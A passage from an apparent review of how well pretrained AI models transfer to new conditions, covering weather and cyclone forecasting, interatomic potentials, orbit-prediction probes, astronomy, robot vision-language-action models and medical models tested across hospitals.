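Standard statistical correction of the ECMWF ensemble cut its missed records to about the level of the AI models, but the AI models still gave more accurate probabilities. The AI models' lead also depends on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 records in 2022 and ECMWF's analyses contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI models lost much of their lead and were behind on some measures. When scored against observations from 5,778 weather stations, they were ahead again, by 7% to 19% depending on the model and the time of day, although each still missed about half the station records.

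Wessel and colleagues examined one variable in one year, and they say they have not ruled out limits on extrapolation. Their result is compatible with that of Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks London's record is ordinary on a summer afternoon in Madrid, so the training data of a global model probably include similar heat, and the transfer between ocean basins suggests that examples from other regions can help. For a storm stronger than any in the global record, no other region can provide a comparable example. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

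### Cyclones in 2025 and the models now in use

Newer probabilistic models also do well at forecasting the positions of cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared them with ECMWF's ensemble on hurricane-strength storms from 2025. FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, and the operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. Both models improved on ECMWF by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally, the opposite of what one would expect if they worked only in ordinary weather.

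FGN and GenCast still predicted peak winds that were too weak, possibly because of their pretraining. The developers pretrained both models on ERA5, which is known to understate the strongest winds in cyclones, and then fine-tuned them on ECMWF's sharper analyses, but the predicted storms remain closer in strength to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues did not isolate the cause, so it is plausible but unproven that a defect in the base model persisted through fine-tuning. The relation between wind and pressure was nearly right, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analyses.

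The study started from storms that formed, so it does not measure how often the models predict cyclones that never form. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles did.

Forecasters nevertheless already use these models. ECMWF began running its own AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, operationally in 2025, and Google DeepMind has been supplying models for cyclone forecasting trials. National services are beginning to blend AI forecasts with other forecasts. Most AI models still need a physics-based system to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, although some newer ones start directly from observations. ECMWF has also improved its physics-based ensemble since 2022 by increasing the resolution.

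### Atoms pushed away from rest

Chemists and materials scientists have a comparable kind of simulator. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics, but it is too slow for large groups or long simulations. A machine-learned interatomic potential imitates it. The model looks at each atom's neighbours, assigns the atom a share of the energy, and adds up the shares:

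E = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

The force on an atom is how steeply this total falls as the atom moves. A program can use these forces to calculate where each atom goes next, and so simulate melting, diffusion or a chemical reaction.

Researchers used to train a new interatomic potential for each material. A universal potential is trained once, on DFT calculations covering most of the periodic table, and a laboratory can then apply it to a material that nobody has simulated before. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three of the first universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*. The largest, MACE-MP-0, had 4.7 million weights and was trained on 1.58 million structures. Meta's UMA, released in 2025, belongs to a later generation trained on far more data, including molecules, catalysts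 and crystals, so the error sizes below may not apply to it.

The three models were trained on data that covered a wide range of chemistry, but mostly with atoms near equilibrium, where the forces on them are small. The data came mainly from the Materials Project, a public database whose calculations move each crystal to its state of lowest energy. Deng and colleagues tested the models on atoms far from equilibrium: at surfaces, around missing atoms, in mixed crystals, and halfway along the route an ion takes through a solid.

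All three models mostly underestimated the energies and forces there, an error the researchers call softening. Suppose an atom is held in place as if by a spring, so that displacing it by *x* ångströms takes 5*x*² electronvolts (eV), and a model predicts 86% of that energy at every displacement. At 0.1 ångström the true energy is 0.05 eV and the model predicts 0.043 eV, a difference few tests would detect. At 0.5 ångström the true energy is 1.25 eV and the model predicts 1.075 eV, which is 0.175 eV too low. A test set drawn at random from the same database would consist mostly of cases like the small displacement.

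These errors are large enough to matter in practice. Deng and colleagues calculated the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross in 110 crystals, which help determine whether a material would work in a battery. MACE-MP-0 was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.30 eV, and most predicted barriers were too low. At room temperature, a barrier 0.30 eV too low makes an ion appear to hop about 100,000 times as often as it does. The models also underestimated the energy needed to mix calcium and magnesium oxides, so they would predict that the two dissolve in each other at too low a temperature. MACE-MP-0 was the least accurate of the three on mixing energy, although it was the largest model and generally showed the least softening.

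Because the error is so regular, correcting it takes little data. The researchers measured it as the slope of a line through predicted forces plotted against true ones, where 1 is correct. More than 90% of 1,000 compounds had a slope below 1 with all three models. For CHGNet on one lithium compound, the slope was 0.859 and the average error was 0.190 eV per ångström. Multiplying the model's energy by a single number, fitted to one high-energy arrangement of atoms, raised the slope to 0.965 and cut the error to 0.166. Fine-tuning all the weights on ten arrangements, one of which was held back to choose the best version, cut the error to 0.125, about a third below its original value. Networks trained from scratch needed far more data to do as well.

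Pretraining saves so many labels here because it has already taught the model the shape of the energy surface, and much of what is left to learn is how steep that surface should be. The ten arrangements and the 100 in the test all came from one simulation of the same compound. The experiment therefore shows that a laboratory can fix the model for a material it is studying with a few DFT calculations, but not that the fix carries over to other materials.

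More data also reduces the softening without removing it. Deng and colleagues point to GNoME, a potential from Google DeepMind, which softened clearly after training on a small dataset and less after training on 89 million structures. They recommend that pretraining data deliberately sample high-energy arrangements of atoms as well as cover more elements. This recommendation applies the task-diversity condition from the theory of transfer to the positions of atoms.

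### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Weather models and interatomic potentials can have learned some physics and still fail outside their training conditions. To find out what a model has learned, researchers need a case where they know the underlying law exactly, such as planetary motion. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but it took Newton's laws to explain why and to solve other problems, such as the tides.

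Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each was a sequence of positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position. It passed the usual test, which uses new examples from the same source, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

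The researchers then tested how the model generalizes from little data. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, together called the state, determine what happens next. A model that relies on the state should give similar answers for similar states. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the state, fine-tuned the model on each, and examined its predictions for the remaining cases. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. The researchers call this method an inductive bias probe, because a model's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some explanations over others when the data allow many.

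They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force of gravity on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison predictor that received the state directly.

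Part of the error in the size of the forces may arise because the training sequences contained little information about the planets' masses, which the comparison predictor was given. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. The missing information cannot explain all of the error, because three of the five formulas also left out distance, which the model could work out directly from the positions.

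In the board game Othello, the list of moves fully determines the board, so this problem does not arise. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, and the networks' top choices were legal about 90% of the time. They then fine-tuned the networks on new tasks and tested whether they gave the same answer for games that had reached the same board, and different answers for games that had reached different boards. Each test is scored so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Pretraining on moves improved the same-board score in four of the five networks but made almost no difference for the Transformer, which scored 0.70 with pretraining and 0.71 without. It lowered the different-board score in all five networks, from 0.84 to 0.62 for the Transformer.

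The researchers found that this was likely because the pretrained networks tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. Pretraining had taught them only enough about the board to choose a legal move. Networks that did better on the probe also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more pieces, so the probe measured something of practical use.

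The experiment by Vafa and colleagues is small by current standards, and its networks were trained only on sequences of positions or moves. But Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, using a network that represented bodies and the forces between them and had Newton's laws of motion built in. This supports Marcus and Davis's argument that domain knowledge should be part of a system's design. Vafa and colleagues' result, like the proof by Yuan and colleagues, shows that success in pretraining is poor evidence of usefulness on a related task.

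### New telescopes and unfamiliar stars

Astronomers want models that transfer because their surveys record billions of objects, but reliable labels exist for only a small and often unrepresentative share. Zhao and Ting reviewed foundation models in astronomy, and some of the results are encouraging. With a frozen encoder and a small labelled set, models of galaxy images match the accuracy of supervised models at sorting galaxies by shape and estimating their distances. SpecCLIP, which aligns spectra from different instruments, adapted to the DESI survey with only a handful of labels, though its accuracy fell for rare kinds of star. But few studies hold out a whole instrument or population, and pretraining often brings no gain where labels are plentiful, as the label curve would suggest.

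They illustrate how a random split misleads with a model that estimates how much of a star consists of elements heavier than helium. The model might use the absorption lines of those elements, which are the direct evidence. It might instead use the star's temperature, if hot stars in the training set happened to be poor in heavy elements, or rely on a quirk of the survey's calibration. Any of the three would give good scores on stars drawn at random from the same survey, because all three patterns are present there. Only the absorption lines would still work with another telescope or in another part of the galaxy.

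Astronomers often obtain labels by fitting a physical model to the spectrum, so a network that matches the labels may only be reproducing the fitting program's output, including its mistakes. Labels from simulations depend on the simulator's assumptions.

Zhao and Ting therefore propose withholding a whole instrument, population, region of the sky, period of time or range of signal quality, then checking whether the model's answers stay accurate and its stated uncertainty still matches its errors. The comparison should also change only the pretraining and keep the labels, final predictor and scoring the same. Few astronomical studies do this. The closest they found to transferable physics is in models such as MPP and Walrus, which train on simulations of many physical systems and can then adapt to one they have not seen. Those models work with clean data and known equations, which is much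 easier than working with observations of the sky.

Testing a model on conditions withheld from training does not always reveal why it failed. An object unlike the training data may be rare, or it may be ordinary but seen under unusual conditions, such as a faint star on a hazy night. For this reason, Zhao and Ting recommend scoring the thinly sampled extremes separately. They also argue that showing a representation follows the physics requires controlled tests that change one physical factor at a time, as a simulator allows.

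## Physical trials: one model for many robots

Physical trials are slow and usually small because somebody has to set out the objects, such as cups, let the robot try, write down what happened and put the objects back. By contrast, researchers can score a weather model on thousands of past forecasts using only a computer. In most cases, the company that built the robot model also chose the tasks. But physical trials measure whether the robot did the job, which is what users care about.

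Developers have worked around part of the shortage of robot data that worried the Stanford group. They start with models that have already learned about objects and language from the web, so the models have less to learn from robot data.

### From pictures and words to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs commands for a robot's motors. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers build one. They usually start with a vision-language model, a language model that also reads images, and continue training it on demonstrations. Each demonstration combines camera images, an instruction and the movements the robot made, often while a person steered it by remote control.

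A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, one after another. The simplest VLAs use some of these tokens to stand for robot movements. At each step, OpenVLA writes seven of them: three for how far the robot's hand should move in each direction, three for how it should turn, and one for the gripper. If the hand can move up to 5 cm either way in one step and the developers divide that range into 200 bins, each bin covers half a millimetre. To move the hand 2 cm to the left, the model writes the token for the matching bin. Stulp and colleagues judge that models of this type transfer poorly in practice.

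Later designs, many of them from the startup Physical Intelligence, produce smoother movement. Its π0-FAST compresses a stretch of motion into a short sequence of tokens. It was the first VLA to learn one general policy (a rule for choosing actions) from all of DROID, a large set of robot demonstrations, and follow instructions in places it had not seen. The company's π0 instead attaches a smaller network, the "action expert", which starts with random noise and refines it into a movement, using what the larger model has extracted from the image.

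Training the action expert and the pretrained part together on robot data made the pretrained part worse at following instructions. In π0.6, the developers therefore stop the action expert's corrections from reaching the pretrained weights, which learn from compressed movement tokens instead.

Ablations give the clearest evidence that pretraining helps robots. According to Stulp and colleagues, studies have repeatedly confirmed that pretraining a VLA's vision-language model on web data matters. Web pages contain almost no motor commands, so what the model learns from them is being reused on a very different kind of data.

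### Pooling the data

Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project, was the first large test of whether robots can learn from one another's data. It pooled demonstrations from different robots in many laboratories. Training on data from several robots improved performance on the tasks in the training set, and the resulting RT-X models performed better than their predecessor, RT-2, on unseen tasks and in unseen surroundings. These results are good evidence for pooling, but they do not show that a robot absent from the pool can use the model without data of its own.

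Developers have used more data as they have tried to build more general robot policies. Stulp and colleagues report that a policy for one narrow task can learn from hundreds of demonstrations, while a recent multi-task study used nearly 2,000 hours of remote-controlled work and popular VLAs use tens of thousands of hours. Ten thousand hours is about five years of full-time work for one operator, so developers also collect data from people wearing sensor gloves or holding a gripper. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese press report, Google DeepMind uses its general model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes, where a robot can practise a task thousands of times with variations.

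### New objects, new places, new bodies

A robot may have to handle a new object or instruction, work in a new room, or do the same job with a different arm. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Web pretraining helps most obviously with objects and instructions. In an early anecdote, RT-2 could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, a name that robot demonstrations would hardly teach. The strongest recent claims are about π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7* as a generalist with "emergent capabilities". Physical Intelligence prompted the model to do a set of kitchen-appliance tasks for which it had collected no demonstrations, with a person coaching it in words. Without coaching, the model made a passable attempt at cooking a sweet potato in one of the appliances, an air fryer, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence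 a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

The air fryer was not entirely new to the model, however. The team searched the training data and found two related episodes, one of a different robot pushing an air fryer closed and one of another robot putting a plastic bottle inside one. Neither showed how to cook with an air fryer, so the model did combine what it had learned in a useful way. But the researchers discovered the overlap only by looking for it. "It's very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from," said Lucy Shi, one of the researchers.

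The best-controlled evidence in the review on new conditions comes from the Toyota Research Institute, where researchers pretrained a policy on a varied set of tasks and then fine-tuned it. Pretraining produced statistically significant gains in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The team deliberately measured both gains and losses from fine-tuning. Few robot studies test for statistical significance or measure such losses.

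A new body is harder because a movement that suits one arm is wrong for another. An arm whose upper and lower segments are both 30 cm long has to bend its elbow to a right angle to put its hand 42.4 cm from its shoulder. If the upper segment is 40 cm long, the elbow has to close to about 73 degrees. A model that learned elbow angles on the first arm would put the second arm's hand in the wrong place. Many developers therefore have the model output the hand's target position and let each robot's own software calculate the joint angles. Others train a separate output layer for each body, or give the model a description of the body as an input. None of these methods handles every difference, since robots also differ in their cameras, appearance and sense of touch.

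Stulp and colleagues say there is little evidence that VLAs can do tasks zero-shot on new bodies, but the π0.7 trials add some. The model folded T-shirts with the UR5e, a two-armed industrial robot on which nobody had collected folding data, and succeeded 80% of the time. The Decoder's *physical intelligence shows robot model with llm like generalization flaws included* reports the company's comparison with experienced human operators, who did about as well when they first tried the task by remote control on that robot. The comparison is sensible because it accounts for the clumsiness of the hardware.

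The precision of the 80% success rate depends on the number of attempts. If it represents 8 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If it represents 80 in 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Even the wider range is far above zero, so the result does establish some transfer to a new body, but that range is too wide to show whether the robot is reliable enough for a laundry.

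Physical Intelligence reports that a single model, π0.7, matched its earlier specialist models, each fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. That is the kind of reuse the Stanford report promised, though the specialists came from the same model family and the company chose the tasks.

### On the production line

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA on 10 November. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the product page, promises control of "any type of robot", but the tests reported at launch feature two: the humanoid Apollo 2, with five-fingered hands, and the Franka Duo, with two-finger grippers. The company tried the model on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. 智东西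 lists some of the tasks:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The listed tasks must be among the most improved. The mug's rise from 29% to 75% is a relative gain of about 160%, well above the 30% to 100% that DeepMind gives for whole categories.

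The factory trial is nearer to real use. DeepMind worked with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on active production lines in Hungary and Germany, which Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) places in Kecskemét and Sindelfingen. The robot, Apollo 2, had to move metal brackets from bulk bins to trays in the order the line needed them. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. They succeeded 96% of the time.

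The trial was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, the duration of the task or the speed of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It is unclear whether the 96% figure refers to brackets or to trays. If it refers to brackets, a tray of ten would come out right only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the model had improved markedly after a few weeks of further training, and that its performance dropped only slightly when it moved to the real line. The trial therefore supports pretraining followed by adaptation, rather than the idea that a model can work without further training.

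Physical Intelligence tested the value of adaptation on laundry folding with the robotics company Weave. It pretrained one version of π0.6 with Weave's data and one without, then fine-tuned both. It reports that including the data cut missed grasps by 42% and halved the number of times a person had to step in. At a customer's site, robots from another partner, Ultra, packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. A full shift of commercial work is a harder test than selected laboratory episodes, but one shift at one site is little evidence of how the robots would perform at another.

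### Tests the developers did not choose

The review's main criticism is that robotics lacks an agreed way to measure transfer. Most benchmarks measure how well a robot does one task. They rarely specify which objects, tasks and robots count as training and which as new, and that distinction may no longer be possible to draw cleanly for models pretrained on web images. Stulp and colleagues want developers to document what the pretraining data covered, show how performance changes with the number of demonstrations, and report the resources used for adaptation along with the score. They also recommend that the person judging a trial not know which model is running. They highlight one method that changes a base task in defined ways, such as using a different object or room, so that evaluators can trace a failure to the change.

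In RoboArena, the laboratories testing the policies choose the tasks, rather than the developers. Each laboratory runs two policies one after the other on the same type of robot and sends the results to a central server. The tests therefore cover many more rooms and objects than one company would think of. Because every laboratory uses the same standard robot, RoboArena cannot test whether a policy transfers to other types of robot. Its pairwise comparisons also show only which policy is better, not whether either is good.

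Robots completed another set of tasks much sooner than the designer of the tasks expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that he thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. Each task took hundreds of remote-controlled demonstrations, so the results show how well the method learns a new skill but not how much the robots could do without demonstrations.

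The robot infrastructure company XDOF publishes the sample sizes for its Ember-0 benchmark, which has a two-armed robot attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives results for OpenAI's general-purpose models, which are not VLAs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. With 480 trials per model, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts. Scores on individual tasks are less certain. With only 30 trials, a model that succeeds about half the time has a margin of error of at least 15 points in either direction.

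Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has an interest in the field appearing active. Its index gives GPT-6.2 Astra odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0, the best policy of October 2024, and language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Yet on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model finishes only one in ten. Each attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs about $12 in computing, which comes to about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task once failures are included.

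### A language model at the controls

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests general language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models control it by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes in different scenes and may keep only the notes and programs it writes. It is then tested in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. This is close to in-context learning, with the model writing its own examples.

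GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied sharply by task. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, and those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. The models did worst with soft or awkwardly shaped objects, which are also the hardest to simulate accurately, so results on physical robots could be better or worse than in simulation.

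The test used new scenes but the same robot throughout, so it covers new places and details but not new robots. It also doesn't show where the skill came from. Playground found that across 21 language models, skill at controlling robots mostly followed skill at coding, with a rank correlation of 0.81. That would make robot control a by-product of general training, a form of broad reuse that few people expected in 2021. However, GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which means about nine times the odds of winning. Playground suspects that the laboratories have begun training their models specifically for robots. If so, some of the newest gains come from the kind of adaptation that VLA developers already do, though only the laboratories know how much.

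## Validation across hospitals: medical images and patient records

Medicine was the Stanford group's main example of a field with plenty of raw data and few labels. It also has an established way to check whether a result holds elsewhere, which robotics still lacks. In external validation, researchers test a model on patients from hospitals whose data was not used to train it. Those patients may be older or sicker, their scans come from other machines, and their doctors may record diagnoses differently.

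The usual score is AUROC, which is the same as the ROC AUC used for tabular data. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. A model may score lower at a new hospital because it transferred badly or because the new cases are harder. Comparing it with a model trained at the new hospital helps to separate these two causes.

### From everyday photographs to eye scans

Developers of medical AI used to start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In *Transfusion*, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested this practice on two large tasks, diagnosing disease from eye photographs and from chest X-rays. According to *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021), ImageNet weights did not significantly improve the results across a range of network designs. Small, simple networks also did about as well as the standard large ones.

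Both tasks had many labels, and according to the label curve, pretraining should stop helping when labels are plentiful. Other studies were more favourable to pretraining. *HistoTransfer* (2021) describes a chest X-ray experiment in which ImageNet pretraining helped significantly, though a network's ImageNet score did not predict its X-ray score. *Transfer Learning for Retinal Vascular Disease Detection* (2022) describes a larger follow-up to the 2019 study, with up to 300 million pretraining images, which found that the benefit depended on using bigger networks and bigger pretraining sets.

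Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, pretrained on medical images instead. Their model, RETFound, learned from 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images, nearly nine-tenths from 37,401 diabetic patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It started from ImageNet weights and then learned to reconstruct retinal images with 75% of each hidden. One version works on photographs of the back of the eye and the other on OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section.

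The researchers compared RETFound with three networks that had the same design and fine-tuning but different pretraining, so the comparison isolates the effect of pretraining. RETFound did best on most tasks and needed fewer labels. With 10% of the labelled data, it beat the other networks at predicting from eye photographs who would have heart failure or a heart attack within three years. On two datasets of diabetic eye disease, it matched them with 45% and 50% of the labels. Pretraining took two weeks on eight powerful processors, but a hospital can fine-tune the model on 1,000 images in about 1.2 hours on one modest processor.

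RETFound did much worse on data from outside Moorfields. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict strokes and heart disease, using a Moorfields dataset that links the eye records of 353,157 patients to hospital admissions. They then tested it on UK Biobank, a national research cohort in which 82,885 people had eye examinations. *Artificial intelligence in stroke risk assessment and management via retinal imaging* reports that AUROC for stroke fell from 0.75 to 0.59 with photographs and to 0.56 with OCT scans. Zhou and colleagues think differences in age, ethnicity and cameras explain the drop.

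Such a model can use age as a shortcut. In one test, the comparison group was on average 5.3 years younger than the heart attack patients, and a formula that used only age scored 0.63, beating two of the pretrained networks. RETFound's score held steady as the researchers narrowed the age gap, which suggests that the model had also learned something about disease.

After fine-tuning for diabetic eye disease on a set of Indian photographs, RETFound scored 0.943 on other photographs from the same set and 0.738 on a French set. Fine-tuning it on French photographs instead raised the French score to 0.884. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.205 drop came from the French set being harder, and the remaining 0.15 from fine-tuning on labelled photographs from another country.

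Later studies of eye models had mixed results. *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* found that RETFound did about as well as ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, at detecting signs of disease. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* reports that several models kept their accuracy on external datasets. A newer model, RetExpert, scored between 0.84 and 0.86 for diabetic eye disease on three external datasets, according to *A test-time clinically adaptive framework for detecting multiple fundus diseases*. It did better than other eye foundation models but worse than systems built for that disease alone.

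In *nnFoundation* (2026), five outside institutions tested the developers' pretrained models for three-dimensional radiology scans without the developers' involvement. The results varied more between datasets and institutions than on the developers' own benchmark.

### Tissue slides and scanners

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue, which many hospitals now scan. A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the software cuts it into small tiles and a foundation model turns each tile into an embedding. A small second network then combines the embeddings to predict, for example, whether the tumour has a certain mutation. Only the second network needs labels, and one label per slide is enough.

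The pretraining sets are huge. Virchow2, a leading model, learned from 3.1 million slides from 225,401 patients, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. Pretraining on tissue also seems to have settled the doubt that Raghu and colleagues raised. Campanella, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 20 clinical tasks in *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models*. According to the summary of the results in *Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models*, the newer models generally beat ImageNet networks, but larger models were not significantly better than smaller ones.

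In *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) independently compared 19 foundation models on 31 tasks, using 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients in 13 cohorts. They trained the networks that make predictions from the models' features only on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour samples, and tested them on cohorts that were not used to pretrain any of the foundation models. The two best models, CONCH and Virchow2, averaged an AUROC of 0.71. They did better on visible tissue characteristics (0.77 and 0.76) than on signs of how far the cancer had spread (0.63 and 0.61).

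They also trained on only 300, 150 or 75 patients, and every model declined by a similar amount as labels became scarce. They call this a weakness, but all 19 models were pretrained, so the experiment doesn't measure how many more labels a network without pretraining would have needed. The mix of tissues in the pretraining data seemed to matter more than the number of images. CONCH, trained on about 1.1 million images with captions, beat BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million. Some models gave weight to pen marks that staff had left on the glass. This did no harm here because the marks were equally common in every category, but a hospital where staff marked only the cancerous slides would get a misleadingly good result.

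Laboratories stain and scan slides differently, which can make a model less accurate. The example images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) show tissue from one centre that is markedly more purple than the same kind of tissue from another. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a system that used UNI, a pathology foundation model, to identify how a laboratory had preserved its tissue. Accuracy was 89% in the hospital where the researchers trained the system and 81% on slides from another scanner by the same manufacturer. On scanners by two other manufacturers, it was 56% and 50%.

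AUROC on those last two sets was still 0.72, so the model could partly rank the slides, but its cutoff between the categories was in the wrong place. A hospital could probably recover some accuracy by adjusting the cutoff with a small number of its own labelled slides. The task is quality control, so these figures may not apply to diagnosis.

The embeddings carry traces of where an image came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) identified which slide a prostate image came from 81% to 90% of the time, using the embeddings of seven pathology models. It recommends that hospitals test a model on their own specimens and watch for worse performance whenever they change how they scan or process them. The problem is partly correctable. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains from extra training designed to remove these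 traces.

### A records model at a second hospital

Hospitals also hold millions of patient records, in which each patient's history is a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. A model can learn from these sequences much as a language model learns from words. Wornow, Xu and colleagues (*The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, 2023) reviewed 84 foundation models for medical records, 50 built on text and 34 on patients' histories. Almost all the models trained on clinical notes had used the same database, from one Boston hospital, and about half of the text models had never been tested on clinical notes.

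Most of the studies reported only predictive accuracy. There was also fairly good evidence that models of patients' histories could reduce the need for labeled data, but few studies of either kind of model had tested other promised benefits, such as cheaper deployment. Very few developers of history models had released their weights, so other hospitals could not build on most of them.

Wornow and colleagues argued that even the accuracy figures left out what a hospital needs to know. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients will develop a complication, and a model catches 8 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It flags 107 patients, 99 of them false alarms. If the nurses can visit only 20, the hospital needs to know how many of the 8 are among the 20 patients the model ranks highest, which AUROC doesn't directly show. They recommended scoring models on the patients whom staff have time to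 help.

Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) addressed the lack of sharing in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* by releasing CLMBR-T-base, a model with 141 million weights trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. The team, which included some of the model's developers, tested it on 37,960 inpatients at a children's hospital in Toronto and 44,055 inpatients at a Boston hospital. The eight tasks included predicting death in hospital, readmission and abnormal blood results. The baseline was gradient-boosted trees trained on each hospital's own data.

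| Average AUROC over eight tasks | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, unchanged, with a local linear predictor | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model after more pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the last row shows a significant improvement over the trees. With extra local pretraining, the model matched trees trained on every label while using only 128 labelled patients per task, under 1% of the examples. In Toronto, nearly half the average gain over the trees came from one task, predicting low sodium, which affected only 92 patients. The trees were still better at predicting long stays in both cities.

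The study reports no score at Stanford, so it compares the Stanford model with foundation models trained from scratch at each hospital. The unchanged Stanford model scored about 0.02 lower on average than these local models. That is a small difference for a model moved from a general health system to a children's hospital where the median age was seven. Part of the gap arose because the Stanford model couldn't read codes missing from its vocabulary, so it processed 51% fewer events in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston than the local models did. Additional pretraining on local records closed the gap, using 60% to 90% less patient data than training from scratch.

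To avoid the vocabulary problem, *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (2026) replaces each code with its description in plain words, which a general language model turns into an embedding. This approach matched CLMBR-T-base across 15 clinical tasks and did significantly better on some tasks in UK Biobank. Since 2023, researchers have gained a public model, a common set of tasks and evidence from more than one hospital, but progress is uneven. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* cites a recent review of language models applied to records in children's and surgical care, which found that most studies still lacked external validation and tests in real clinical work.

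### The same cry with two labels

Borrowed data can also make a model worse, an effect called negative transfer. Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, measured this effect using recordings of crying babies that parents or other carers had labelled with a reason, such as hunger or pain. The recordings are not hospital data and the labels are not diagnoses, but few medical studies have measured negative transfer so directly.

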